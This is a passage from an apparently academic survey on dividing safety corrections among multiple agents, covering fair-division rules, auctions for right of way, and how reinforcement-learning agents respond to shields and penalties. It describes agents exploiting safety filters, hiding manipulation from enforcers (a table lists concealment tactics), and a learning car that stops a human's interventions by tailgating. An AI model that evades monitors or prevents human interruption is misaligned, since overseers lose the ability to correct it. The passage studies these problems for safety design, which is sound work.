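Other rules become possible if we drop anonymity, efficiency or strategy-proofness. Giving each user a third of the power is anonymous and strategy-proof, but it wastes power because the user that wants 20 units gets 13⅓ more than it wants. Proportional division is anonymous and efficient, but users can gain by lying about how much they want. A fixed priority order, in which each user in turn takes what it wants from what is left, is efficient and strategy-proof, so users have no reason to lie, but it favours whoever is at the front.

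The proof assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent has an ideal amount and is worse off the further it gets from that amount in either direction. *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) shows that the result holds without Sprumont's assumption that preferences are continuous. But it does require that each agent has an amount beyond which it doesn't want more. If the smallest user can store or sell spare power, it can ask for 40 units under the uniform rule and receive 33⅓ instead of 20.

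*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies claimants who always want more. It cites an earlier proof that if such claimants can claim freely up to a common limit, a wide range of rules lead to equal shares, which on the power line would be 33⅓ units each. The paper's own question is how much false claims must cost to keep claimants honest, given that honest claimants also have to pay to prove what they are due.

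Their answer depends on how much a claimant's award changes when its claim changes by one unit. Proving an honest unit must cost no more than the smallest such change, or claimants will claim less than they are due. A false unit must cost at least as much as the largest change. Under proportional division and the uniform rule, the smallest change can be zero or close to it, and the largest can be a full unit or close to it. These rules therefore guarantee honesty only if proof is free and each false unit costs the claimant at least one unit.

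Zumer and colleagues prove that the TAL-1/N rule works for the widest range of costs. With three claimants, it keeps them honest if proof costs up to a third of a unit and false claims cost at least two thirds. On the power line, this rule cuts every request by the same amount. If the largest user asks for 70 units instead of 60, it gains 6⅔ units, but the ten false units cost it two thirds of a unit each, which cancels the gain. Equal cuts were easy to manipulate when lying was free, but they can be a good choice if the operator can punish false claims.

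### Posing as several agents

Another weakness of the uniform rule is that it protects small requests, so a large user can gain by pretending to be several small ones. In this example, the largest user still wants 60 units in total.

| How the largest user asks | Its total under equal cuts | Under proportional cuts | Under the uniform rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for 60 | 53⅓ | 50 | 40 |
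| Two requests for 30 | 50 | 50 | 53⅓ |
| Three requests for 20 | 48 | 50 | 60 |

If the largest user splits its demand between two identities, its total under the uniform rule rises from 40 to 53⅓ units. With three identities, it gets everything it wants, and the middle user's supply falls from 40 units to 20. Under proportional cuts, the largest user gets 50 units whether or not it splits its demand.

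Equal cuts instead reward users for combining their requests. If the two smaller users submit one joint request for 60 units, they receive 50 between them rather than 46⅔. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) gives examples of both effects.

de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proved that proportional division is the only rule under which agents can never gain by splitting or merging their claims. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, showed that this holds for claims that are rational numbers even if agents can split only into identical copies. But proportional division rewards exaggerated requests. It follows from these results that no rule which hands out all the available power can resist both false amounts and false identities.

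The enforcer therefore has to verify either who the agents are or what they need. A grid operator that knows who owns each connection can use the uniform rule without checking how much power each customer needs. If it can measure needs but cannot tell who owns each connection, proportional cuts are safer.

False identities also work against an enforcer that changes as few agents as possible. If the line carries only 85 units, the enforcer can cover the deficit of 35 by correcting either the middle user or the largest. If the largest user poses as two agents that want 30 each, correcting just one of them can't cover the deficit, so the enforcer has to correct the middle user every time.

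### Urgency, agility and entitlement

If an enforcer gives priority to urgent tasks without checking whether they are urgent, every agent will describe its task as urgent. The ranking then contains no information, and the tie-break determines which agent yields.

Ranking requests by order of arrival rewards agents that file early. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2022), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies. They argue that once airspace becomes congested, a first-come-first-served rule gives strategic operators a reason to reserve as much of it as possible, as early as possible. A surveyor who could fly at any time of day might then block an urgent delivery. CNA (2023), a US research organisation, describes a simulation in which operators filed at different times before take-off, and shorter notice led to significant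 imbalances in delay. Aviation Today (2023) reported a concern that operators might fill an area with planned flights, keep others out and then never fly.

Software agents have the same incentive. In a database that protects older transactions, a program can gain priority by opening a transaction before it has any work to do. Aircraft avoid the problem by breaking ties with transponder addresses, which a pilot cannot change to win a conflict.

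Capability-based shares give agile agents a reason to hide their agility. The two robots in the earlier example can brake at 3 and 1 metres per second squared and, with 2 metres to spare, may approach each other at up to 4 metres a second. If the agile robot claims it can manage only 1, its share of the braking falls from three quarters to half. This speed limit also falls, to about 2.8 metres a second, so both robots lose time but stay safe.

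Exaggerating braking ability is more dangerous. The cumbersome robot may claim that it can also brake at 3 metres per second squared, to gain more freedom to approach while the two are far apart. This raises the speed limit to about 4.9 metres a second, but at that speed the pair would need 3 metres to stop and has only 2. A false report about brakes can therefore cause a crash, whereas a false request for power changes who gets the power but leaves the line safe.

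Agents also gain from similar lies under other rules for dividing a correction. In Lyu and colleagues' method, every owner would choose the lowest possible altruism score, and agents with equal scores can block each other. In Autenrieb and Spiller's auction, a strategic agent could always bid infinity, as if it were unable to make the correction, and leave it to the other agent.

Rules based on fault reward agents for doing things only to gain an entitlement. If the first vehicle to enter a crossing may continue, drivers have a reason to speed up as they approach it. If each user's entitlement to power depends on how much it drew last year, the smallest user may run its heaters in summer to qualify for more.

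### Free riding in teams

An agent free rides if it leaves the others or the enforcer to keep the system safe. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that controlling free riding requires an outsider who can run incentive schemes that do not balance the budget. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof for a team in which everyone can see the total output but not each member's effort. If the members divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it leads them all to choose the efficient level of effort.

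Suppose output falls by 1 because one member slacked off. Nobody knows who it was, so the rule can deter slacking only by cutting every member's pay by about 1. In a team of ten, that would cut total pay by 10. But the team has only 1 less to share, so total pay can fall by only 1.

Suppose each unit of care by an agent adds 1 to the team's benefit, and *a* units of care cost the agent *a*²/2. The efficient choice is one unit each. If two agents split the benefit equally, each receives half of what its care adds and chooses half a unit. With ten agents, each chooses a tenth of a unit.

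The remedy in Border's notes is to pay each member a fixed sum if the total reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. In the two-agent example, the target is 2 units of care, and each agent could receive 0.9 for reaching it. One unit of care costs an agent 0.5, so both do their part if each expects the other to. But if each expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing, because reaching the target alone would cost 2. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) adds that breaking the budget does not generally achieve the best result when the members dislike risk.

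Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) makes a similar argument about vehicles. Suppose two vehicles collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each owner compensates the other, each still bears $25,000, the same as with no liability, although the accident cost $50,000. If they pay the damages to the state instead, each bears $50,000 and has a reason to demand safer vehicles and drive less.

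For the same reason, neither vehicle can receive the penalty at the crossing. Suppose the vehicle that the enforcer stops pays c to the one that crosses. When both try to go, each is equally likely to gain 1 + c or lose c. Each therefore gains 0.5 on average, however large c is, so both still try to go every time.

Holmstrom's free-rider problem disappears where the enforcer can observe what each agent contributes. For example, it can measure how hard each robot brakes, so it can assign each one a share of the safety constraint and check that the robot meets it. Free riding is more likely in actions that are harder to observe, such as whether an operator cleans its sensors or tests its software.

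### What an enforcer can detect

Some regulators plan to watch for manipulation and adjust the rules when they find it. Seuken and colleagues consider this flawed because the data may look healthy despite manipulation. They compare it to school admissions in which parents have learned to rank first a school that is likely to accept their child. Most children then get their recorded first choice, even if the system works badly.

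An enforcer's records can be misleading in the same way. If the enforcer at the crossing always stops B and penalises it, B will no longer ask to go when A is there. The number of corrections then falls to zero, even though B gives way every time.

| Manipulation | What could reveal it | How an agent could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for too much power | power left unused when supply is plentiful | lower its request when supply is plentiful |
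| Reserving airspace it does not need | flights that never take off | make pointless flights |
| Arriving too fast to stop | speed measurements | hardly at all |
| Overstating its braking ability | a brake test | hardly at all |
| Understating its braking ability | harder braking in an emergency | brake gently in every test |
| Posing as several agents | a register of owners | use separate companies |
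| Exaggerating urgency or cost | documents and audits | rely on facts that only it knows |

Under proportional cuts, the operator can't detect the false request for 90 units by measuring power use, because the largest user receives 60 and uses all of them. The operator would have to inspect what the user needs. If it checks one request in 20, the penalty must be worth more than 200 units to outweigh the gain of 10.

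### Agents that share a goal

Agents that share a goal have no reason to shift a correction to one another. If both vehicles at the crossing care only about their combined payoff, neither minds which goes first. On the power line, if a unit of power is equally useful to everyone, the largest user's lie moves 10 units from its teammates to itself and gains the team nothing. If its teammates need the power more, the lie sets back the goal they share.

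Drones owned by the same firm can still gain by making each other wait if each is trained to maximise its own deliveries. Even a team with a shared goal may rely too much on the enforcer. If the team isn't penalised for corrections, two vehicles can both keep trying to go and leave the enforcer to choose between them. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (2024) suggests that learning agents might exploit a safety filter in this way to perform better.

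## How learning agents and road users respond to correction

An agent can learn to exploit an enforcer without reasoning that it would benefit. If it learns by trial and error, it repeats actions that earned high rewards, and corrections change which actions earn them. What it learns depends on which action gets credit for the result and whether being corrected reduces its reward.

### Which action gets the credit

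Suppose a vehicle chooses Go, but the enforcer makes it wait, and it receives 0, the reward for waiting. The training program could record this as the result of Go or Wait. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes four ways to record a correction. The right-hand column applies each to this vehicle, with a penalty of 1.

| What the program records | Entry after the correction |
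|---|---|
| The chosen action | Go earned 0 |
| The chosen action, with a penalty | Go earned −1 |
| The executed action | Wait earned 0 |
| Both, with a penalty on the chosen action | Go earned −1, Wait earned 0 |

Under the first option, Go looks no worse to the agent than Wait. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield replaces every unsafe choice with a safe action. The agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training. The third option doesn't teach the agent to avoid Go either. It gives an accurate value for Wait but leaves the estimate for Go unchanged, and that estimate will be high if the vehicle has often crossed an empty road.

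Könighofer and colleagues nevertheless recommend tying the reward to the executed action, because otherwise the shield can disrupt the link between an action and its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice for the critic, the part of the program that estimates how good an action is. But the best choice depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from what their current policy would do, which excludes actions substituted by the enforcer. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect the executed action to suit off-policy algorithms better, since these can also learn from actions their current policy didn't choose.

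### A penalty that teaches only one side

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues base every agent's reward on the joint action the agents carried out, and subtract a fixed penalty only from agents whose action the shield changed. When the orange agent tries to move into blue's cell and the shield holds it back, only orange loses 1, which seems right because blue was standing still.

In a symmetric conflict, two agents can learn different things from the same rule. Suppose A and B both want to cross and the enforcer always stops B. Crossing is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and being stopped carries a penalty of 1. Each agent keeps an estimate of the value of Go, starting at 0, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. After one conflict, A's estimate is 0.1 and B's is −0.1. B already prefers to wait, while A's estimate rises towards 1 with each further conflict.

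B has learned to yield, but A has learned nothing about the danger, because the enforcer has never corrected it. The pair would stay safe even if someone switched the enforcer off. But if two vehicles that had trained in A's position met at a crossing with no enforcer, both would go.

The penalty also goes to the agent the shield corrects, even if another agent caused the danger. The fewest-agents criterion would have allowed the shield to move blue out of orange's way instead. Blue would then have received the penalty and started to learn that standing still is a mistake.

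Experiments by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues are early evidence that agents can still learn well under this arrangement. Each agent gained 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The table gives averages after 1,000 training runs with CQ-learning.

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield |
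|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 |

The shield prevented every collision. With it, the reward more than doubled on the MIT map and barely changed on the other maps. Only the shielded agents received a penalty, so the comparison can't show how much the penalty contributed. The absence of collisions doesn't show that the agents learned to avoid them, because the shield blocks collisions whatever the agents have learned.

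### Penalties and reliance on the enforcer

In later work on single agents, Krasowski and colleagues compared several kinds of enforcer on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone, using five learning algorithms. Training went better when the agent was penalized each time the enforcer intervened.

The clearest evidence on reliance comes from Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it exactly would break the rules. An enforcer made the smallest correction that kept each drone safe, and the drone lost points equal to α times the squared size of that correction. They then tested the drones with the enforcer on and off. A perfect flight would score 250.

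| Penalty weight α | Score with the enforcer | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The drone trained with a penalty weight of 1 was the best of the four while the enforcer worked, but almost useless without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowered the score by less than 2% and, on average, removed the dependence on the enforcer, although scores without it then varied widely. All four drones broke the limits when the enforcer was off, but those trained with larger penalties did so less often.

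Leaving the enforcer out of training also caused problems. Drones trained with neither the enforcer nor a penalty broke the limits in 83% of training steps, compared with 0.2% for drones trained with the enforcer. The drones trained with neither scored 222 when flying freely but only 200 once the enforcer was switched on, because they kept trying to exceed limits they had not been trained to respect. On a real drone, training with the enforcer raised the score from 264 to as much as 316, out of a possible 375. But training with an ordinary penalty for breaking the limits, and no enforcer, achieved 312, so most of that gain did not require the enforcer in training.

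Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an ideal agent would never propose an action that needs correcting. A single agent can always propose the corrected action itself and get the same result without the penalty. This reasoning fails when several agents choose at once, because B cannot tell whether the enforcer will correct Go without knowing what A chooses. B can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by waiting every time, even when A would have waited too.

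With several agents, the form of the penalty also affects the team's total penalty for a given division of the correction. On the power line, the three users exceed the capacity by 20 units. With a weight of 1, the total penalties are as follows.

| Correction | Fixed penalty of 1 per corrected agent | Penalty equal to the squared cut |
|---|---|---|
| One user gives up all 20 units | 1 | 400 |
| Each user gives up 6⅔ units | 3 | 133 |

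A team that learns from its total reward would therefore lose more reward from a shared cut under the fixed penalty and more from a concentrated cut under the squared one. The penalty can work against the designers' rule for dividing the correction.

Some researchers leave the penalty out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can ignore the enforcer during training and still, in the long run, perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. In *FAITH* (2026), which includes experiments with humanoid robots, the reward contains no safety term, and the agent adapts to corrections only through their effect on its task. These results concern performance with the enforcer running, so they don't conflict with the drone's failure without it. A designer who can guarantee that the enforcer will never fail has much less need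 for a penalty.

It is less clear whether this holds for groups. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm that normally settles on a good policy will still do so with a shield, as long as the corrections don't change over time. If A is still learning, B's Go may need correcting every time this week and hardly ever next week, even though the shield's rule is the same. And if a fair enforcer alternates between the vehicles but B can't see whose turn it is, the same choice in the same situation will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

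Designers can also use the frequency of corrections to estimate how safe an agent would be alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a bound of this form:

risk without the enforcer ≤ risk with the enforcer + chance of needing an intervention

If an agent has an accident in 0.1% of runs with the enforcer and would need an intervention in 2% of runs, its risk without the enforcer is at most 2.1%. A and B together would do very well on this test after B has learned to yield, because they hardly ever need correcting. But the bound applies only to the conditions in which the interventions were measured, so it doesn't cover A's risk when A meets a vehicle that has not learned to yield.

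### Learning from corrections to others

An agent can also change its behaviour in response to corrections to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Both cars learn from rewards for arriving quickly, and Bob's car gets a small penalty for following too closely. Bob's car learns to tailgate anyway, because Adam then stops braking. As a result, Adam is afraid to brake even when it snows and he needs to.

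Bob's car learned from Adam's interventions in the other car and made those interventions stop, although nobody corrected Bob's car itself. The example is a thought experiment, but each step follows from ordinary reward learning.

El Mhamdi and colleagues want agents to learn as if nobody had ever interrupted them, whereas a penalty is meant to make them learn from the correction. Both aims can be reasonable. A shield corrects an agent because of a danger the agent should learn to avoid. But Adam may brake because of something outside the car's model, such as the snow, and a car that learns to prevent his braking loses a safeguard.

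The goal of dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions. First, the agents must keep trying every joint action in every situation, however long they train, even as the probability that they obey an interruption approaches 1. Second, what an agent learns from a step must not depend on how often people interrupt, given the situation, the actions taken and the agents' current estimates.

Whether agents meet the second condition depends on what they can observe. If A sees both vehicles' actions, it can keep a separate estimate for each joint action. When someone makes B wait, A records the result under "A goes, B waits", which is accurate no matter why B waited. Interruptions then affect how often A updates each estimate, but not what it learns from each update. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents meet both conditions if they explore enough and their learning rule does not depend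 on the interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method that updates estimates using the best available next action, qualifies. SARSA, which uses the next action the agent actually takes, must be modified.

Agents that record only their own actions fail the second condition even in a very simple game. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, so it picks 0 in 10% of rounds. The first agent earns a reward in 10% of the rounds in which it picks 0. If an operator forces the second agent to pick 1 in 90% of rounds, the first agent's success rate with 0 falls to 1%, so it lowers its estimate of 0's value even though the payoffs have not changed.

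The remedy is to signal every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and to have them all discard that step. This can waste a lot of experience. If operators interrupt each of ten agents independently in 10% of steps, at least one agent is interrupted in 65% of steps, and all ten discard those steps.

Discarding interrupted steps also works better with a human's stop button than with a shield. At the crossing, the shield intervenes only when both vehicles choose Go. If both discard those steps, the only steps they keep in which they chose Go are those where the other vehicle waited, so Go seems to succeed every time. Both would learn to go at every meeting, and the shield would have to intervene each time. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that interruptions depend on the situation before the agents choose, not on the combination of actions they pick.

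Even when the conditions hold, interruptions can influence who yields. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that if a game has several stable outcomes, interruptions may lead the agents to settle on one of them by making some situations more common. The crossing has two stable outcomes, since either A or B can go first. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove their results for agents that store their estimates in a table, and leave neural networks to future work.

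### When only some agents have a shield

On public roads, some agents will have an enforcer and others will not. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, tested mixed groups of this kind. They gave each agent its own shield, of a type that makes unsafe actions less likely without necessarily ruling them out:

new probability of an action = old probability × chance that the action is safe / chance that the old policy is safe

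Suppose a vehicle would go 80% of the time, and the shield rates Go as 25% safe and Wait as certainly safe. The old policy is safe with probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The new probability of Go is 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.5. If two such vehicles choose independently, both go in 25% of meetings, down from 64% without shields. This is a large improvement, but still far from the guarantee a central shield gives. The formula rules out an action only if the shield rates it as certainly unsafe.

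"Safe" in these experiments means following a rule the researchers wrote, usually a rule to cooperate, so the results are weak evidence about physical accidents. In one test, two agents moved around a 5 by 5 grid with a stag and two plants. An agent earned 2 for harvesting a plant. If both reached the stag together, each earned 10, but an agent that attacked it alone lost 2. Agents without shields mostly harvested plants instead of hunting the stag. When both agents had a weak shield, which mattered only near the stag, they averaged 14 successful hunts per run by the end of training, and a stronger shield led to more.

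Chatterji and Acar then gave the stronger shield to only one of the two agents. This pair harvested fewer plants and caught significantly more stags than a pair with no shields, but caught fewer stags than a pair with two. Since a hunt succeeds only if both agents take part, the agent without a shield must have become more cooperative. It still broke the rule far more often than its partner.

The change did not clearly make the agents better off. They also made more failed attempts on the stag, so when they had separate neural networks, their rewards were about the same as with no shields. Rewards rose sharply only when the two agents shared all their networks, and those rewards varied greatly between training runs. With shared networks, the agent without a shield learned partly from its partner's experience, so having a more predictable partner does not fully explain its behaviour. Each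 setting had only three training runs of 500 episodes, and the agents were still improving when training stopped.

The 2025 revision extends the tests to groups of five, with anywhere from none to all of the agents shielded. One of the games is a public goods game, in which each agent either keeps its coins or puts them into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally:

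payoff = f × total contributions / number of agents + coins kept

The formula shows which agents can profit from others. Suppose five agents have one coin each, f is 2, and the shield makes its agents contribute while the others keep their coins.

| Shielded agents | Payoff with a shield | Payoff without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
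| 5 | 2 | – |

Every additional shield raises the group's total, but an agent without one always earns a coin more than an agent with one. The first two agents to adopt a shield would be worse off than if no agent had one. An operator that maximises its own payoff would want every other agent to have a shield.

It is unclear whether the agents behaved this way, because Chatterji and Acar report results only for the whole group, not separately for agents with and without shields. A higher group average could mean that every agent gained or that some were free riding on the others. The shield in this partly shielded test was also deterministic, so the shielded agents could not respond to free riders by contributing less often.

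The revision also proves that a group of agents with fixed policies is at least as safe with shields as without them, by the shields' own rules. The proof does not cover policies that change, and other agents may learn to take more risks once they find that a shielded agent gives way.

### People who know that a car will yield

Pedestrians are like the agent without a shield. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball uses game theory to argue that because self-driving cars will avoid risk, people will be able to step out in front of them with impunity. This might make neighbourhoods better for walking, but it would also make the cars slow in cities, which could put people off using them.

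If a pedestrian in the crossing game gains 1 by crossing first and loses 9 in a collision, crossing is worthwhile when the chance that the car fails to yield is below 10%. The pedestrian therefore waits if human drivers fail to yield 20% of the time, but crosses if self-driving cars always yield.

Pedestrians can exploit a clearly marked robotaxi more easily than an identical car that blends into traffic. If they can recognise self-driving cars, they can step out in front of the first one on the road. Otherwise, with these numbers, they start stepping out only when more than half the traffic is self-driving, because the average risk then falls below 10%.

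However, a loss of 9 is far too small to represent a collision for a pedestrian. If the loss is 999, crossing is worthwhile only when the chance of the car failing to yield is below 0.1%, so pedestrians would need to be almost certain that the car has seen them and can stop. If they doubt its sensors or braking distance, they could keep giving way to it for a long time, even if its software always tries to yield.

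Millard-Ball's argument is a prediction, and so is the result of Di, Chen and Talley's model, in which people take less care around autonomous vehicles than around each other. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), an early field experiment, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, so that the car appeared to be driving itself, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians generally dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

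This counts against the idea that people will immediately treat a driverless car as harmless. It is weak evidence about long-term exploitation, because the car was unfamiliar and people had little chance to learn how it behaved. Bob's car began to tailgate only after learning over many trips when Adam would not brake. A comparable test with pedestrians would have to follow the same people over months of encounters with the same kind of car, and compare how often they step out in front of it and in front of human drivers.

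## Auctions and credits for the right of way

In an auction for the right of way, agents bid to go first. An agent that would lose a lot by waiting can pay to avoid having its action corrected, and the other agents' actions are then corrected more. Without an auction, an agent can delay others without paying, as a pedestrian does by stepping out in front of a self-driving car. The enforcer uses the bids only to choose among safe joint actions, so a low bidder may have to wait but is no less safe.

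### Paying what the other agent bid

Suppose waiting at the crossing costs A 3 units and B 1 unit, and each owner knows only its own cost. If the winner paid its own bid, A would try to bid just above B's bid. If A guessed too low, B would go first and A would wait, at a cost of 3 units instead of 1.

In a second-price auction, the higher bidder goes first but pays the other's bid. Suppose waiting would cost A 3 and B 1. If both bid their true costs, A goes first and pays 1. Neither can gain by lying, because an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does. If B bid 4, it would win but pay 3 to avoid a loss of 1. If A bid 0.5, it would save the payment of 1 but lose 3 by waiting.

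The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, named after three economists, extends this to larger groups. The enforcer chooses the safe joint action with the lowest total reported cost, and each agent pays for the burden its presence puts on the others:

payment = others' cost under the chosen joint action − lowest cost the others could have had without this agent

At the crossing, B loses 1 because A is there and would otherwise lose nothing, so A pays 1.

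In the earlier example, a bus must turn across the paths of two cars. Suppose the bus would pay up to 5 to avoid waiting, and each car would pay up to 2. The cars' total is only 4, so the bus goes and pays 4. An enforcer that changes as few agents' actions as possible would have stopped the bus.

If one car falsely reports a cost of 6, the cars' reported total rises to 8 and the bus has to wait. But the lying car must then pay 3, which is more than the 2 it saves. If both cars report 6, neither pays anything, because the other's 6 alone would still exceed the bus's 5 and make it wait. The VCG rule therefore protects against one liar but not against two cars that collude or belong to the same firm.

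The payment also has to go to someone who cannot influence it. If A's payment went to B, B would gain by bidding 2.9 instead of 1, because it would still lose the auction but would receive 2.9. The auction also has to end while both vehicles can still stop, since a vehicle going too fast to stop will get priority without bidding.

### Auctioning relief from a correction

Corbin and colleagues use payments of this kind to divide a correction that the agents can share. When the intended actions fall short of the safety constraint, they calculate the safety deficit S and auction "avoidance credits", which entitle an agent to do less of the correcting. The credits always add up to 1. An agent with credit cᵢ must contribute

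correction of agent i = (1 − cᵢ) × S / sum of (1 − c) over all agents involved

With two agents, each agent's share of the correction equals the other's credit. If agent 1 has 70% of the credit, it covers 30% of the deficit and agent 2 covers 70%.

Each bid has two parts, a price per unit of credit and the most credit the agent wants. The auctioneer serves the highest price first. Suppose agent 1 offers 3 per unit for up to 0.7, and agent 2 offers 2 per unit for any amount. Agent 1 gets 0.7 and agent 2 gets the remaining 0.3. Without agent 1, agent 2 would get 0.7 more, which is worth 1.4 at its own price, so agent 1 pays 1.4. Agent 2 pays nothing, because agent 1 doesn't want the last 0.3.

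The agents take turns revising their bids until none can do better. This "progressive second price" auction comes from earlier research on sharing network bandwidth. Each agent's best price is what a little more credit would be worth to it at the amount it requests. If all the agents bid this way, the final division maximizes the credits' total value, and no agent has to disclose how it would value every other amount. Corbin and colleagues' method runs a new auction only when the intended actions first become unsafe or the set of agents involved changes. Between auctions, each agent keeps its credit and adjusts its correction as the deficit grows or shrinks.

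### A test with four robots

In their experiment, robot 1 drove in one direction along a track and met robots 2, 3 and 4 coming the other way, one after another. The robots moved at a constant 0.1 metres a second and could only steer. The researchers gave every robot the same formula for the value of credit:

value of credit c = γⁿ × (1 − e^(−kc))

Here n is the number of conflicts the robot has already been in, k is 5, and γ is 8. Each additional conflict therefore makes credit eight times as valuable to the robot.

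At the best division between two robots, a little more credit is worth the same to both, because otherwise moving some from one to the other would raise the total value. For robot 1 against a newcomer, this means

γⁿ × e^(−kc) = e^(−k(1 − c))

which gives

c = (k + n ln γ) / 2k

| Robot 1 meets | Its earlier conflicts | Its credit | Its share of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 50% |
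| Robot 3 | 1 | 0.708 | 29% |
| Robot 4 | 2 | 0.916 | 8% |

The baseline was a central enforcer that minimized the total squared change. Both methods kept the robots at the required distance but divided the extra steering differently.

| Robot | Steering under smallest change (radians) | Under the auction (radians) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.201 | 3.395 | −35% |
| 2 | 1.610 | 1.664 | +3% |
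| 3 | 1.713 | 2.147 | +25% |
| 4 | 2.178 | 3.458 | +59% |
| All | 10.702 | 10.664 | −0.4% |

Robot 4 took on most of the work that robot 1 was spared, and the total barely changed. This is good evidence that an auction can move a correction from one real robot to another without adding much to the group's total work.

The test is much weaker evidence of fairness over time. The rising valuation was built into it, so robot 1 was bound to win more credit at each meeting. The formula also counts a robot's conflicts without considering how much of the correction it made in each. Robot 4 steered more in one conflict than robot 1 did in three. If the two met again immediately, the difference between their three and one earlier conflicts would still be two, so robot 1 would again get 0.916 of the credit. With a difference of three, the formula gives more than 1, so the robot with more conflicts would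 get all the credit and never have to yield.

### What truthful bidding leaves out

The truthful-bidding result covers the price of credit but not the intended action that each agent declares, and an agent can gain by exaggerating that action. In the earlier example of two robots facing each other, both want to travel at 1.5 metres a second and the deficit is 1. With equal credit, each slows to 1. If robot 1 claims to want 2.5, the deficit rises to 2 and each robot must slow by 1 from its declared speed. Robot 1 then travels at 1.5, the speed it wanted, and robot 2 drops to 0.5.

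In general, an agent that overstates its intended action has to give back only its share of the excess, and the other agents cover the rest. In this model, the value of credit doesn't depend on the size of the deficit, so the lie doesn't raise the price either. Agents that noticed the larger deficit might bid more for credit, but the proof doesn't guarantee that this would cost the liar enough to deter it.

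With three or more agents, an agent can gain by lying about its demand even if it buys no credit. Suppose the three users of the power line exceed its capacity by 20 units, and the largest user, which wants 60, buys no credit. It bears half the cut, 10 units, and receives 50. If it asks for 80 instead, the deficit doubles to 40, its half of the cut rises to 20, and it receives the full 60 it wanted.

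The largest user bears only half of the deficit because each agent's share is proportional to 1 − c, where c is its credit. With N agents, the credits add up to 1, so the sum of (1 − c) is N − 1, and no agent can bear more than 1/(N − 1) of the deficit. Even if losing 20 units would barely affect the largest user, the auction cannot take more than 10 from it. With ten agents, the largest possible share is 11%, compared with 10% under an equal split. The auction can exempt one agent completely, but it can do very little to shift the correction to the agent it would affect least. Corbin and colleagues note that their method may also put agents from separate conflicts into the same auction, which makes N larger still.

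The conversion also does not account for what each agent can physically do. If the line's capacity falls to 70, the deficit is 50, and a user without credit could have to give up 25 units, which is impossible for the user that draws only 20. Likewise, a car whose brakes currently have no effect on the danger could receive a share of the correction that it cannot deliver. In both cases the correction falls short and the safety guarantee fails. Corbin and colleagues plan to add control limits.

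Agents also bid without knowing how long the conflict will last. A robot that accepts 71% of the correction keeps that share until the next auction, so it may have to steer away for one second or for ten. Corbin and colleagues propose adding predictions so that agents can bid on the whole manoeuvre.

### Paying for space in the air

One way to stop agents exaggerating their intended actions is to have each one report how undesirable every possible path would be for it, then charge it for the full effect of its report on the others. *Paying for Space* (Chakrabarti and Dixit, 2026) applies this idea to aircraft that share a landing corridor. Each aircraft reports how heavily it weights distance from its goal and use of its controls. A central planner finds collision-free paths and draws a boundary between each pair of aircraft at every moment. Each aircraft then reports where it would prefer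 the boundaries, and the planner averages each pair's answers. Each aircraft can then choose its own path within its space.

The payments follow the VCG formula, which guarantees honesty only if the planner finds the lowest-cost allocation. This planner uses an approximate method to find a good allocation, so an aircraft can still gain by lying. In 70 simulated runs with three aircraft, one aircraft multiplied its reported costs by 100. It gained an average of 240,000 cost units without payments and lost an average of 2.74 million with them, although it still gained in some of the runs with payments.

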